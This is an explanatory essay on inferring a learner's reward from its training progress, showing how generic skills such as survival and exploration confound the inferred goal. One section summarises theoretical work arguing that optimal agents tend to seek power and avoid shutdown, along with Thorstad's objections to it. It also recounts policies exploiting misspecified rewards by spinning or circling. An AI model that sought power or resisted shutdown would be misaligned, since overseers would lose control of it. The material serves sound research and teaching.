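# Generic skills as a confound when inferring a learner's reward from its progress

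## Reading a goal from a learner's improvement

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its goal. Most methods assume the agent is an expert. A smaller family of methods instead observes a learner, an agent whose behaviour changes with training, and uses the change as evidence. If the learner is getting better at pursuing its own goal, then whatever its later behaviour contains more of is probably something it wants. But a learner improves at many things at once. Moving well, staying alive and finding the way around would improve under almost any goal, so an observer who infers the goal from the improvement may mistake these generic skills for the goal itself.

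### States, rewards and returns

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, which contains everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For a car, the state would be its position, speed and heading, and the traffic around it. The agent takes an action a, such as turning the wheel, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a run with a beginning and an end, such as one drive or one game, is an episode.

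The reward R(s, a) is a number that the model attaches to each step, high where things go well for the agent and low where they go badly. It encodes the goal. (Some authors let it depend on the state alone.) The return is the total reward over a trajectory, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over time. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore raise the return by leading to a state with a high reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

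Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior" and identifies its central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Degeneracy matters less for plain imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that an algorithm can produce a policy that performs close to the expert's level, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward.

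### From experts to novices

Methods built for expert demonstrators become unreliable when the demonstrator is bad at the task. For example, a driver in her first week may stall at junctions and clip the kerb. Such a method searches for a reward under which these mistakes are close to the best she could do, and a policy trained on that reward will make them too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as looking for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, when the demonstrator may simply have carried out her intentions badly.

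The same objection applies to people who know how to act but are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries a range of genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. If the service treats her early choices as near-optimal, it gets her taste wrong.

A series of attempts in a known order may reveal more about a learner's goal than any single attempt. One reason is that the series can cover more situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new racing circuit. An observer sees her in dangerous situations as well as safe ones and can learn which to avoid, whereas an expert might never enter the dangerous ones. The order also helps, because seeing a poor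 drive followed by a better one gives the observer some information about what "better" means to this driver, while a single poor drive is compatible with a great many goals.

One way to use that information is to model the learning process itself, as Ramponi and colleagues do. They assume that the learner changes its policy by small steps in the direction that most increases its expected return, and they look for the reward that best predicts the steps they observe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) poses a similar problem and assumes that the observer knows the learner's step size. The other way is to ignore how the learner learns and use only the order of its attempts. This requires much less knowledge, which is why it is more common in large experiments. However, it assumes that later attempts are generally better, and Ramponi and colleagues note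 that human learning includes mistakes that can temporarily worsen performance.

### The ranking loss

Methods that use only the order need a way to turn "trajectory j is better than trajectory i" into pressure on a reward function. Let J_i and J_j be the totals that a candidate reward gives to the two trajectories. The standard choice sets the probability that j beats i at

P(j beats i) = exp(J_j) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))

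This is the Bradley–Terry model, introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Here too, the probability depends only on the gap, J_j − J_i.

The ranking loss is the sum of −log P over all the ranked pairs. Training adjusts the inferred reward to reduce this loss, which is small when higher-ranked trajectories get larger totals. Suppose a candidate reward gives an early attempt a total of 1 and a later attempt a total of 3. The probability that the later one is ranked higher is e³ / (e¹ + e³), or about 0.88, so the loss for that pair is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the totals were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69, and if they were reversed, the loss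 would be about 2.13.

The formula usually adds up the reward in a clip without discounting, which Christiano and colleagues interpret as assuming that the judge doesn't care when in the clip good things happen. They also include a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one option is plainly better.

The loss rules out the all-zero reward because any strictly ranked pair contradicts it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, add that a ranking rules out a constant reward too, which is true when all the attempts last equally long. If later attempts last longer, a constant positive reward gives them larger totals and fits the ranking.

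Once the reward fits the ranking, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train a new policy on it. In reward extrapolation, the hope is that the reward keeps increasing for behavior better than any in the data, so that the new policy outperforms every attempt it contains. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), from the 2019 paper by Brown, Goo and colleagues, often produced such policies for simulated robots and Atari games.

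### Where the order comes from

The loss needs an order and is indifferent to its origin. Researchers have used four sources.

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare, and they typically answered in three to five seconds. Human judgements like these are noisy. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare recordings of Atari play and took the most common of six answers for each pair. The resulting labels agreed with the true scores between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game.

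In most of the T-REX experiments, researchers trained an agent on the true reward and saved checkpoints, which are copies of its policy, at intervals during training. They recorded a trajectory from each checkpoint and ranked the trajectories by true score. The reward-learning step receives the ranked trajectories without their scores, so it still has to infer why some are better.

A time-based ranking ignores scores and treats trajectories from later in training as better than earlier ones. The T-REX paper also tried this on its robot tasks, because an observer might then only need to watch an agent learn.

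A ranking based on injected noise needs no learner. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), the method of Brown, Goo and Niekum, trains a policy to copy some demonstrations, mixes in growing amounts of random action, and ranks the less noisy trajectories higher. This relies on the assumption that performance falls steadily as noise rises. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that the assumption may fail in more complex domains.

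These sources differ in how much the label depends on the goal. A judge who knows that the driver is heading for the harbour can rank a clumsy drive to the harbour above a smooth drive to the airport, and a true score will do the same. A date or a noise level shows only that one trajectory came later or involved less randomness, so the observer has to assume that such trajectories serve the goal better.

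### Skill as a confound

Learners with different goals can improve in many of the same ways, which can mislead an observer trying to infer those goals. For example, two novice drivers, Anna and Ben, live in the same street and begin lessons in the same week. Anna wants to be able to drive to the harbour and Ben to the airport, which lies the other way. After ten weeks, both steer steadily, brake in time and keep to their lane. These are generic skills, abilities that raise return under most of the rewards a learner might have. Anna also now takes a turn at the end of the street that Ben does not. That difference is goal-specific change, the part of a learner's change in behaviour that would differ if its reward were different.

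The observer now has two measured features of each drive. The policy's feature counts are the expected totals of these features over an episode. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Drive | Minutes kept in lane | Kilometres nearer the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, week 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna, week 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben, week 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, week 10 | 3 | 0 |

A reward of one point for each minute in lane gives Anna totals of 1 and 3, so the loss is 0.13, as in the earlier calculation. A reward of one point for each kilometre nearer the harbour gives the same totals and the same loss. Any mixture of the two whose weights add up to one does too. The observer therefore cannot tell from Anna's progress whether she wants to reach the harbour or merely to stay in lane.

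Ben's progress separates the two candidates, but it favours the lane reward, which fits him as well as it fits Anna. The harbour reward gives his later drive only a 0.27 probability of beating his earlier one, a loss of 1.31. An observer who pooled the two drivers and looked for one reward to explain both improvements would choose lane-keeping, the only item in the table unrelated to either driver's destination.

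This makes skill a confound, a factor that rises with the ranking and so can be mistaken for what the learner wants. Lane-keeping would have improved from week 1 to week 10 whichever destination the driver had in mind. Because this improvement is about equally likely under "harbour" and "airport", it gives little reason to favour either.

A good fit to the ranking also offers little protection. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) fitted rewards with this same loss to more than 50,000 ranked pairs, using labels from the true reward, then trained policies on the learned rewards. In a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, the learned reward ordered 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly. The policy trained on it folded the arm and spun, and succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the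 true reward. In a task where a robot feeds a patient, nearly every trajectory in the data approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even past it.

Tien and colleagues trace such failures partly to nuisance variables, features that correlate with the preferences but are irrelevant to the true reward. In the reaching task, removing these features from the input greatly improved the trained policy. Generic skill is harder to handle because it affects how well the learner performs. Anna needs to stay in lane to reach the harbour. To remove lane-keeping from the list of features, an observer would first have to know that she cares about it only as a means, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

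### Using a skill and valuing it

The claim that lane-keeping serves Anna's goal is about her return. It means that, with the roads as they are, she gets more of what she wants by staying in lane. If she values lane-keeping, which is a claim about her reward, then time in lane matters to her even when it doesn't help her get anything else, and she would give up something else to have more of it. The drives in the table support the claim about return. An observer who adds a reward for lane-keeping to the inferred reward function is claiming that she values it, usually without noticing.

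The two claims predict different behaviour only when circumstances change. If the city opens a tram line to the harbour, Anna may well take the tram, whereas a person who valued driving in lane would stay in the car. A policy trained to collect points for minutes in lane would circle the ring road indefinitely, since arriving anywhere would stop the points. The video game CoinRun is a well-known case from reinforcement learning with the same structure. The coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts that agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Observers can tell the two apart only on a level where the coin is somewhere else.

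The distinction between goals and means is easy to miss because a reward that credits means can be an excellent training signal. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 1,400 automatically labelled comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped because it gave credit to any behaviour that high reward usually follows. If so, the inferred reward trained agents better partly because it described the goal less accurately, and a policy's success is weak evidence that the inferred reward it was trained on matches what the learner wanted.

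## Why shared skills dominate the direction of improvement

The table of Anna's and Ben's drives had one feature for skill and one for the goal. Most learners improve on many generic features at once, while their goal may show in only one or two. The generic features make up most of the difference between an early checkpoint and a late one, so an observer who infers weights from that difference will put most of the weight on the generic features.

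### Splitting the change

Suppose the reward is linear in a list of measured features φ(s), with one weight for each:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + w_2 φ_2(s) + …

Let μ(π) be the feature counts of a policy π, discounted in the same way as the return. The expected return is then w · μ(π), so it depends on the policy only through its feature counts. Linearity is a weaker assumption than it looks because, as Brown and colleagues note, the features can be as complex as the activations of a deep neural network.

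Between two checkpoints, the feature counts of a learner with goal g change by

Δ_g = μ(late) − μ(early)

Now imagine training one learner for each goal in some set, under the same conditions, and averaging their changes. If c is the average, each learner's change has two parts:

Δ_g = c + d_g

The common part c is what learners gain on average across the goals, and d_g is the goal-specific change, which averages to zero over the set. An observer with a single learner sees only the sum of the two. The split depends on which goals are in the set. If they all involve living a long time, survival belongs to the common part, but the common part would be smaller if the set also included racing to the exit.

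### Fitting one ranked pair

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method chooses reward weights by maximum margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) explains that this means picking the reward that most separates the value of the expert's policy from the value of worse ones. In *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025), the exact step is to find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, that maximizes the smallest of the products w · (μ_E − μ_i), where μ_E holds the expert's feature counts and μ_i those of each policy found so far. Without the limit on length, multiplying every weight by ten would widen the margin.

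With one ranked pair, the late checkpoint takes the expert's place and the early one is the only comparison. The problem reduces to maximising w · Δ_g, which equals the length of w times the length of Δ_g times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when w has length 1 and points the same way as Δ_g:

w = Δ_g / ‖Δ_g‖ = (c + d_g) / ‖c + d_g‖

The inferred weights are therefore proportional to the whole change, common part included.

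Gradient descent on the ranking loss gives the same direction. For a linear reward, the gradient of −log P with respect to the weights is −(1 − P) Δ_g, where P is the probability that the later checkpoint ranks higher. Each step therefore adds a positive multiple of Δ_g to the weights, so if they start at zero, the learned weights point along Δ_g.

The ranking requires only that w · Δ_g be positive. Half of all possible directions satisfy this condition, usually including the learner's true reward. The maximum-margin fit selects the direction in the middle of that half.

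### Red gems and blue gems

Two hypothetical agents are learning to move through a maze full of hazards and gems. One is rewarded only for red gems and the other only for blue. An observer measures four features and divides each by its standard deviation across trajectories, so that steps and gems are on a comparable scale. The invented figures below show how the features change between an early and a late checkpoint.

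| Feature | Red-seeker's change | Blue-seeker's change | Common part | Red-seeker's specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cells visited | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red gems | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Blue gems | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Each learner also picks up more gems of the colour it doesn't want, because an agent that lives longer and covers more ground comes across more gems of every colour.

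The squared length of the red-seeker's change is 4 + 4 + 1.96 + 0.16 = 10.12. The two generic features, surviving and visiting cells, contribute 8 of this, so they receive about 79% of the squared weight in the inferred reward. The part common to both learners accounts for 95%, because it also includes the gems that both gained.

The two inferred rewards are almost the same. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is (4 + 4 + 0.56 + 0.56) / 10.12, or 0.90. The cosine similarity between the red-seeker's inferred reward and its true reward, which has weight only on red gems, is 0.44. By this measure, the red-seeker's inferred reward is much closer to the blue-seeker's inferred reward than to the red-seeker's true reward.

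The error matters once someone trains a policy on the inferred reward. Collecting one spread fewer red gems lowers that reward by 1.4 (before scaling w to length 1), while three quarters of a spread of extra survival raises it by 1.5. The trained policy would therefore give up the gems for the extra survival, but the red-seeker would not.

These results depend on how the observer scales the features and which ones it records. If the observer used a larger unit for the two generic features, so that each changed by 1 instead of 2, their share of the squared weight would drop to 49% and the cosine between the two inferred rewards to 0.76. If the observer instead recorded five generic features, each changing by 2, their share would be 90%, even though the learner behaved the same way. Methods that fit a neural network to raw observations avoid choosing a scale by hand, but the network will still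 learn some features more easily than others.

### What a second comparison adds

After the first pair, Abbeel and Ng's full method trains a policy on the current weights, adds it to the comparisons and fits the weights again. Suppose the policy trained on the red-seeker's inferred reward improves on the early checkpoint by (3, 3, 1.0, 0.6). It survives longer and explores more than the red-seeker but collects fewer red gems. The second comparison is then (−1, −1, 0.4, −0.2). Adding it removes most of the confound, since the weights that best satisfy both comparisons have about 95% of their squared size on red gems, with small negative weights elsewhere.

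An observer who only ranks a learner's past attempts never compares them with a policy trained to maximize the candidate reward. Brown and colleagues consider it an advantage that ranking avoids solving a reinforcement learning problem inside the inference loop, and it does make inference faster.

Additional checkpoints from the same learner can add little information about its reward. Brown and colleagues prove that randomly drawn ranking constraints shrink the set of possible rewards exponentially, so seven would be enough to rule out 99% of it, but they note that nobody can draw constraints at random in practice. If a learner improves steadily along one line, every pair of its checkpoints differs in the same direction, so every pair rules out the same half of the possible rewards.

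Brown and colleagues also argue that features more common in better trajectories are likely to correlate positively with the true reward, and that an observer can ignore features that are equally common in all trajectories. Survival does correlate with the true reward, but it may matter to the learner only as a means. A feature that stays constant can still matter to the learner. If a learner wanted to avoid trampling flowers and managed it from the first episode, its trajectories would not differ in this respect, so ranking them would not reveal the preference.

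### A whole history of checkpoints

An observer with many checkpoints could look for the main line along which they vary. The usual tool is principal component analysis, whose first component is the direction in which a set of points has the largest variance. Suppose the feature counts at checkpoint t are

μ_t = μ_1 + a_t Δ_g + noise

where a_t rises from 0 to 1 over training. The variance of the history then consists of Var(a_t) ‖Δ_g‖² along Δ_g, plus the variance of the noise. If the noise is equally large in every direction, the first component matches Δ_g exactly. If it isn't, the match is still close as long as the learner's progress varies much more than any one direction of noise. Principal component analysis ignores the order of the checkpoints, so the component has no sign, and the observer needs the ranking to say which end is better.

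The first component may not match the total change when the path bends. Suppose the red-seeker first learns to survive and explore, changing by (2, 2, 0.4, 0.4), and then learns to go for red gems, changing by (0, 0, 1, 0). The total is the same as before. With checkpoints evenly spaced and half of them in each stage, about 86% of the first component's squared weight falls on the two generic features, more than their share of the total change. Even with nine tenths of the checkpoints in the second stage, the figure is 76%, because the first stage covers much more distance. It falls to zero only if the observer drops the first stage altogether, which leaves the component pointing at red gems alone.

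The same arithmetic would apply to a table of scores for many language models if one general ability raised most of them.

### When the common part stops dominating

Several things can make the common part smaller. The numbers in the table below are again invented, and the blue-seeker's change is always the mirror image of the red-seeker's.

| Situation | Red-seeker's change | Squared weight on the two generic features | Cosine between the two inferred rewards |
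|---|---|---|---|
| As above | (2, 2, 1.4, 0.4) | 79% | 0.90 |
| Generic skills already learned | (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 0.4) | 4% | 0.55 |
| Dense reward for the goal | (0.5, 0.5, 3, 0.2) | 5% | 0.18 |
| Exploration back to its early level | (2, 0, 1.4, 0.4) | 65% | 0.84 |
| Exploration below its early level | (2, −1, 1.4, 0.4) | 70% | 0.86 |

Generic skills often have a ceiling. An agent that already survives to the time limit can't survive any longer, so most of the remaining change between two checkpoints after that point concerns the goal. However, late checkpoints may differ only slightly, which makes sampling noise matter more. Some confusion also remains, as the cosine of 0.55 shows, because both learners still get better at collecting gems in general.

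A dense reward, one that arrives at nearly every step, lets a learner pursue its goal before it has learned much else. If a maze is full of gems, even a clumsy agent can start preferring red ones. When the reward is sparse, the learner may have to survive and search for a long time before it can show any preference.

Exploration is a less reliable remedy. Many agents explore less as they settle into a routine, so the count of visited cells falls again. If it returns to its early value, the feature drops out of the direction of improvement. If it falls further, both learners share a decline, and the observer infers that both are penalized for visiting new cells. The generic share of the direction then rises again.

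### Usefulness averaged over goals

The common part c came from imagining many learners with different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do something similar for the states of an environment. To investigate whether highly capable artificial agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, they first defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

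For a known reward R, the optimal value V*_R(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and acts as well as possible. Turner and colleagues average this over a probability distribution D of rewards:

average optimal value of s = E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s) ]

A state has a high average if an agent there could do well under many of the rewards in D. They then make two corrections. They subtract R(s), since an agent has no control over the state it starts in, and they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which keeps the number finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The result is their measure POWER:

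POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of one such number. If the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there, the POWER is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. Extra options help because the agent can pick the best one once it knows its reward.

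Turner and colleagues give a formal reason to call survival a generic skill. They take the rules of Pac-Man without its scoring and treat "game over" as a state the agent can never leave. They prove that, for most rewards, an agent maximising its average reward avoids immediate death, because a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

POWER assumes perfect play, which a learner hasn't reached, so an appendix defines a version for imperfect agents. This version replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows how to produce for each reward. In the appendix's example, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and gets the average of one reward, 0.50. Once it has found three of the five final states, it gets the expected best of three, 0.75, and when it knows all five, it gets the expected best of five, 0.83. As it learns, the agent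 becomes more able to pursue goals in general, including goals it doesn't have.

A rise in general ability may not appear in feature counts, because they record only what a learner does. For example, a red-seeker that has mapped the whole maze can reach more places than before, even if it now visits fewer. The appendix's measure instead captures what a learner could do.

Higher POWER also doesn't always mean a better choice. In another of their examples, one route leads to three final states, and a second leads more directly to two of them. The first has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second is the best choice for two thirds of rewards, because for most goals the first is a detour. A learner heading for one particular state may therefore pass up states that are useful on average, so these states would play a smaller part in its improvement than POWER alone suggests.

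### Which rewards count

An average over rewards depends on their distribution D, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If D puts all its probability on a reward for being in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER of any state.

They respond by considering every version of a distribution that results from swapping which states receive which rewards, rather than relying on one distribution. Whichever distribution they start from, a state that offers at least the same options as another, up to a relabelling of states, has more POWER than the other in at least as many versions as it has less. Under similar conditions, actions that keep more options open are also optimal for most of the versions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends this tendency from optimal agents to a range of less capable ones, including agents that learn from their environment.

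But counting every swap equally is itself a choice of weights. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some versions may be more likely to occur than others, and later acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this objection with the example of an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, and the count doesn't show that it could easily have had others. Similarly, someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding crimes to the list of options increases the number of shuffled values that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one.

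Thorstad's second objection concerns how the world is divided into states. In the example, a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. Once the agent enters the network, it can never leave, and it does things like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled rewards favour entering it. Thorstad argues that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally and treat the network much like a shutdown, so counting states proves little about the agent's behaviour. As with the observer who recorded five generic features instead of two, a finer description gives more weight to whatever it divides.

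Thorstad argues against the claim that artificial agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is much stronger than anything the confound requires. He doesn't dispute that some survival is useful for nearly any goal that takes time to achieve. His argument does show that an observer can't establish which skills are generic by counting imaginable rewards. She needs some idea of the goals this learner might plausibly have. If the goal is to finish a race as soon as possible, for example, survival time will fall as the learner improves, because its episodes will end sooner.

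### Paying for useful intermediate states

Adding a reward for skill is harmless if it leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards have this property in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards as guidance.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A forward step now gains 2 points and a backward step still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it takes a step forward and a step back, and it can score more by circling indefinitely than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from Randløv and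 Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The solution is to attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and to pay the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the bicycle's potential is 0, 3, 6 and 9 at successive points on the way, with γ = 1. A forward step still earns 2, but a backward step now earns −4, so going out and back earns −2 in total, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

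Over a whole trajectory, nearly all the extra rewards cancel:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why the remainder is harmless. The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, and the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero if the trajectory never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two rewards that differ only in this way have the same optimal policies, which limits how precisely an observer can recover a reward from behaviour.

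In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that a learner given these shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of how good each action is already include the potential. The shaping acts like advice given before learning starts and leaves the goal unchanged.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that in episodic tasks, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where the episode finishes, so it can change which policy is best. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the problem arises because each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the final state to subtract its potential.

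A constant survival bonus can change which policy is best only if episodes can end. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive. In a task that never ends, this is potential-based shaping with Φ = −1/(1 − γ) in every state, so it doesn't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common belief that a loop can earn no shaping reward, and this bonus is a counterexample, since every step around a loop earns a point. Once episodes can end, however, the potential must be zero at the end, so the final step has to earn 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. That is the discounted total the agent would have earned by surviving forever. An ordinary survival bonus omits this final reward and so gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

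Exploration bonuses have the same weakness. If an agent earns a point for each new cell it visits, wandering can be worth more than finishing. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts such bonuses into potential form, using a potential that may vary over time but is zero at the last step. The agent therefore still receives bonuses during the episode, but the best policy stays the same.

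Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless one knows more about the environment. Such a reward can still be harmless, as a small survival bonus is when gems are worth far more or when every episode lasts equally long.

The rewards in the gem example have no such guarantee. They depend only on the agent's current state, w · φ(s), while a potential-based reward depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. If the agent can always stand still as well as move, a reward that depends only on the current state fits the potential-based formula only if it is constant, and in a task where any step might be fatal, that constant must be zero. An observer who concludes that the red-seeker values survival and exploration has therefore added reward terms that can change the best policy.

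## What a learning history can identify in theory

An observer who weights features by how much they improved uses no information about how the learner learns. An observer who knows the learning process can infer the reward more accurately, and in favourable cases can separate skill from goal completely. Some knowledge of the learning process is necessary, because behaviour alone is compatible with any reward.

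### Rewards and planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as whatever turns an agent's reward into its behaviour. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's competence and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and wants to know R.

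Even an observer who knows the agent's policy π perfectly cannot rule out any reward. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward it is given and always returns π, so that reward and planner together explain the behaviour.

Other pairs of planner and reward are less artificial. Anna's driving fits a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever she does at each moment and 0 for anything else. It also fits a planner that always picks the worst route for its goal, combined with a wish to stay away from the harbour. In general, if a planner p and a reward R together explain a policy, reversing both explains it too.

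Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out these explanations by preferring simpler ones, because simplicity favours the wrong pairs. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any pair that explains π contains enough information to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. The planner that ignores its input needs almost no code beyond π, whereas a realistic account of someone's biases and wishes needs more. Reversing a realistic pair adds only a couple of minus signs. They concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is shortest.

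Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove most of the ordinary ambiguity about its reward, but it can't show which parts of the agent's behavior come from its reward and which from the way it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating the two requires "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation can't supply.

### Many planners, one reward

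A learner's checkpoints π_1, π_2, …, π_n come from planners that share one reward R, so that p_i(R) = π_i for each checkpoint. The checkpoints alone don't rule out any reward, because the observer can pair any reward with planners that ignore it and produce the same checkpoints. Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that their setting also covers agents whose behaviour depends on the past, because the state can include the whole history. A learner is such an agent, so its entire course of learning counts as one policy.

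An assumption that connects the planners helps identify the reward. The weakest such assumption is that each checkpoint is better than the last under the learner's own reward. This rules out the zero reward. It also rules out the reversed reward, under which Anna would have gotten worse over the ten weeks.

Assuming that the learner improved does not exclude a reward for lane-keeping, since lane-keeping also rose. It also does not exclude a reward of 1 for every action that the final checkpoint would have taken. The final checkpoint gets the highest possible total under that reward, and earlier checkpoints do better the more closely they resemble it. Such a reward gives credit for every skill the learner ended up with. Assuming improvement therefore determines the sign of the reward but does not remove the confound. To remove it, an observer needs to know how one checkpoint turns into the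 next.

### Inverting one step of learning

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, showed that two consecutive policies can be enough if the observer knows the learning rule. Their learner values some randomness for its own sake. At each step it earns its reward plus αH, where the entropy H is highest when it chooses evenly among its actions and α sets how much that is worth. Its soft Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect, including later entropy bonuses, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π_1. In a soft policy improvement, the learner switches to a new policy that favours actions with high Q-values:

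π_2(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

The observer can run this backwards. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = α ln π_2(a | s) + c(s), where c(s) is unknown but the same for every action in the state. The Q-value consists of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, so subtracting the second part leaves the reward:

r̄(s, a) = α ln π_2(a | s) + αγ E_{s′}[ KL(π_1(· | s′) ‖ π_2(· | s′)) ]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in the next state and is zero if they agree. The unknown c(s) acts as a potential, so r̄ differs from the true reward only by potential-based shaping and has the same optimal policy.

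A generic skill can improve equally under different rewards, as an invented example shows. Anna first decides whether to take the car out or stay at home. If she takes it, she turns left to the harbour, which earns 1, or right to the airport, which earns 0. Suppose α and γ are both 1 and she begins by choosing at random. Taking the car is then worth 0.5 in expected reward plus an entropy bonus of 0.69 for the second choice, while staying at home is worth 0. After one soft improvement, she takes the car 77% of the time and, when she does, turns left 73% of the time. Ben, who earns 1 at the airport instead of the harbour, would take the car just as often.

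Anna's car use has gone up by 0.27 and her arrivals at the harbour by 0.31, from 25% to 56% of days. An observer who weighted these two features by their improvement would disagree with the formula and conclude that she values taking the car out nearly as much as reaching the harbour.

| What Anna does | True total | Total under the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | −1.46 |
| Takes the car, turns right | 0 | −1.46 |
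| Takes the car, turns left | 1 | −0.46 |

Every recovered total is 1.46 below the true one, so the differences between totals are correct. No separate reward is inferred for taking the car out, because the learning rule already predicts that a learner who loves the harbour will take the car more often.

Jacq and colleagues checked the formula on a small grid. A learner that moved at random scored −19.7, then 0.72 after one soft improvement. A policy trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum. They then looked for a version of the reward that depended only on the state, which matched the true reward up to a small constant. Agents avoid a square in the middle of the grid because of the dynamics rather than its reward, so the match is some direct evidence that the method can tell a means from an end.

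To apply the result, the observer must know both policies exactly, as well as α, the discount factor, and how the environment responds to each action. If she has only trajectories, she has to estimate the policies first.

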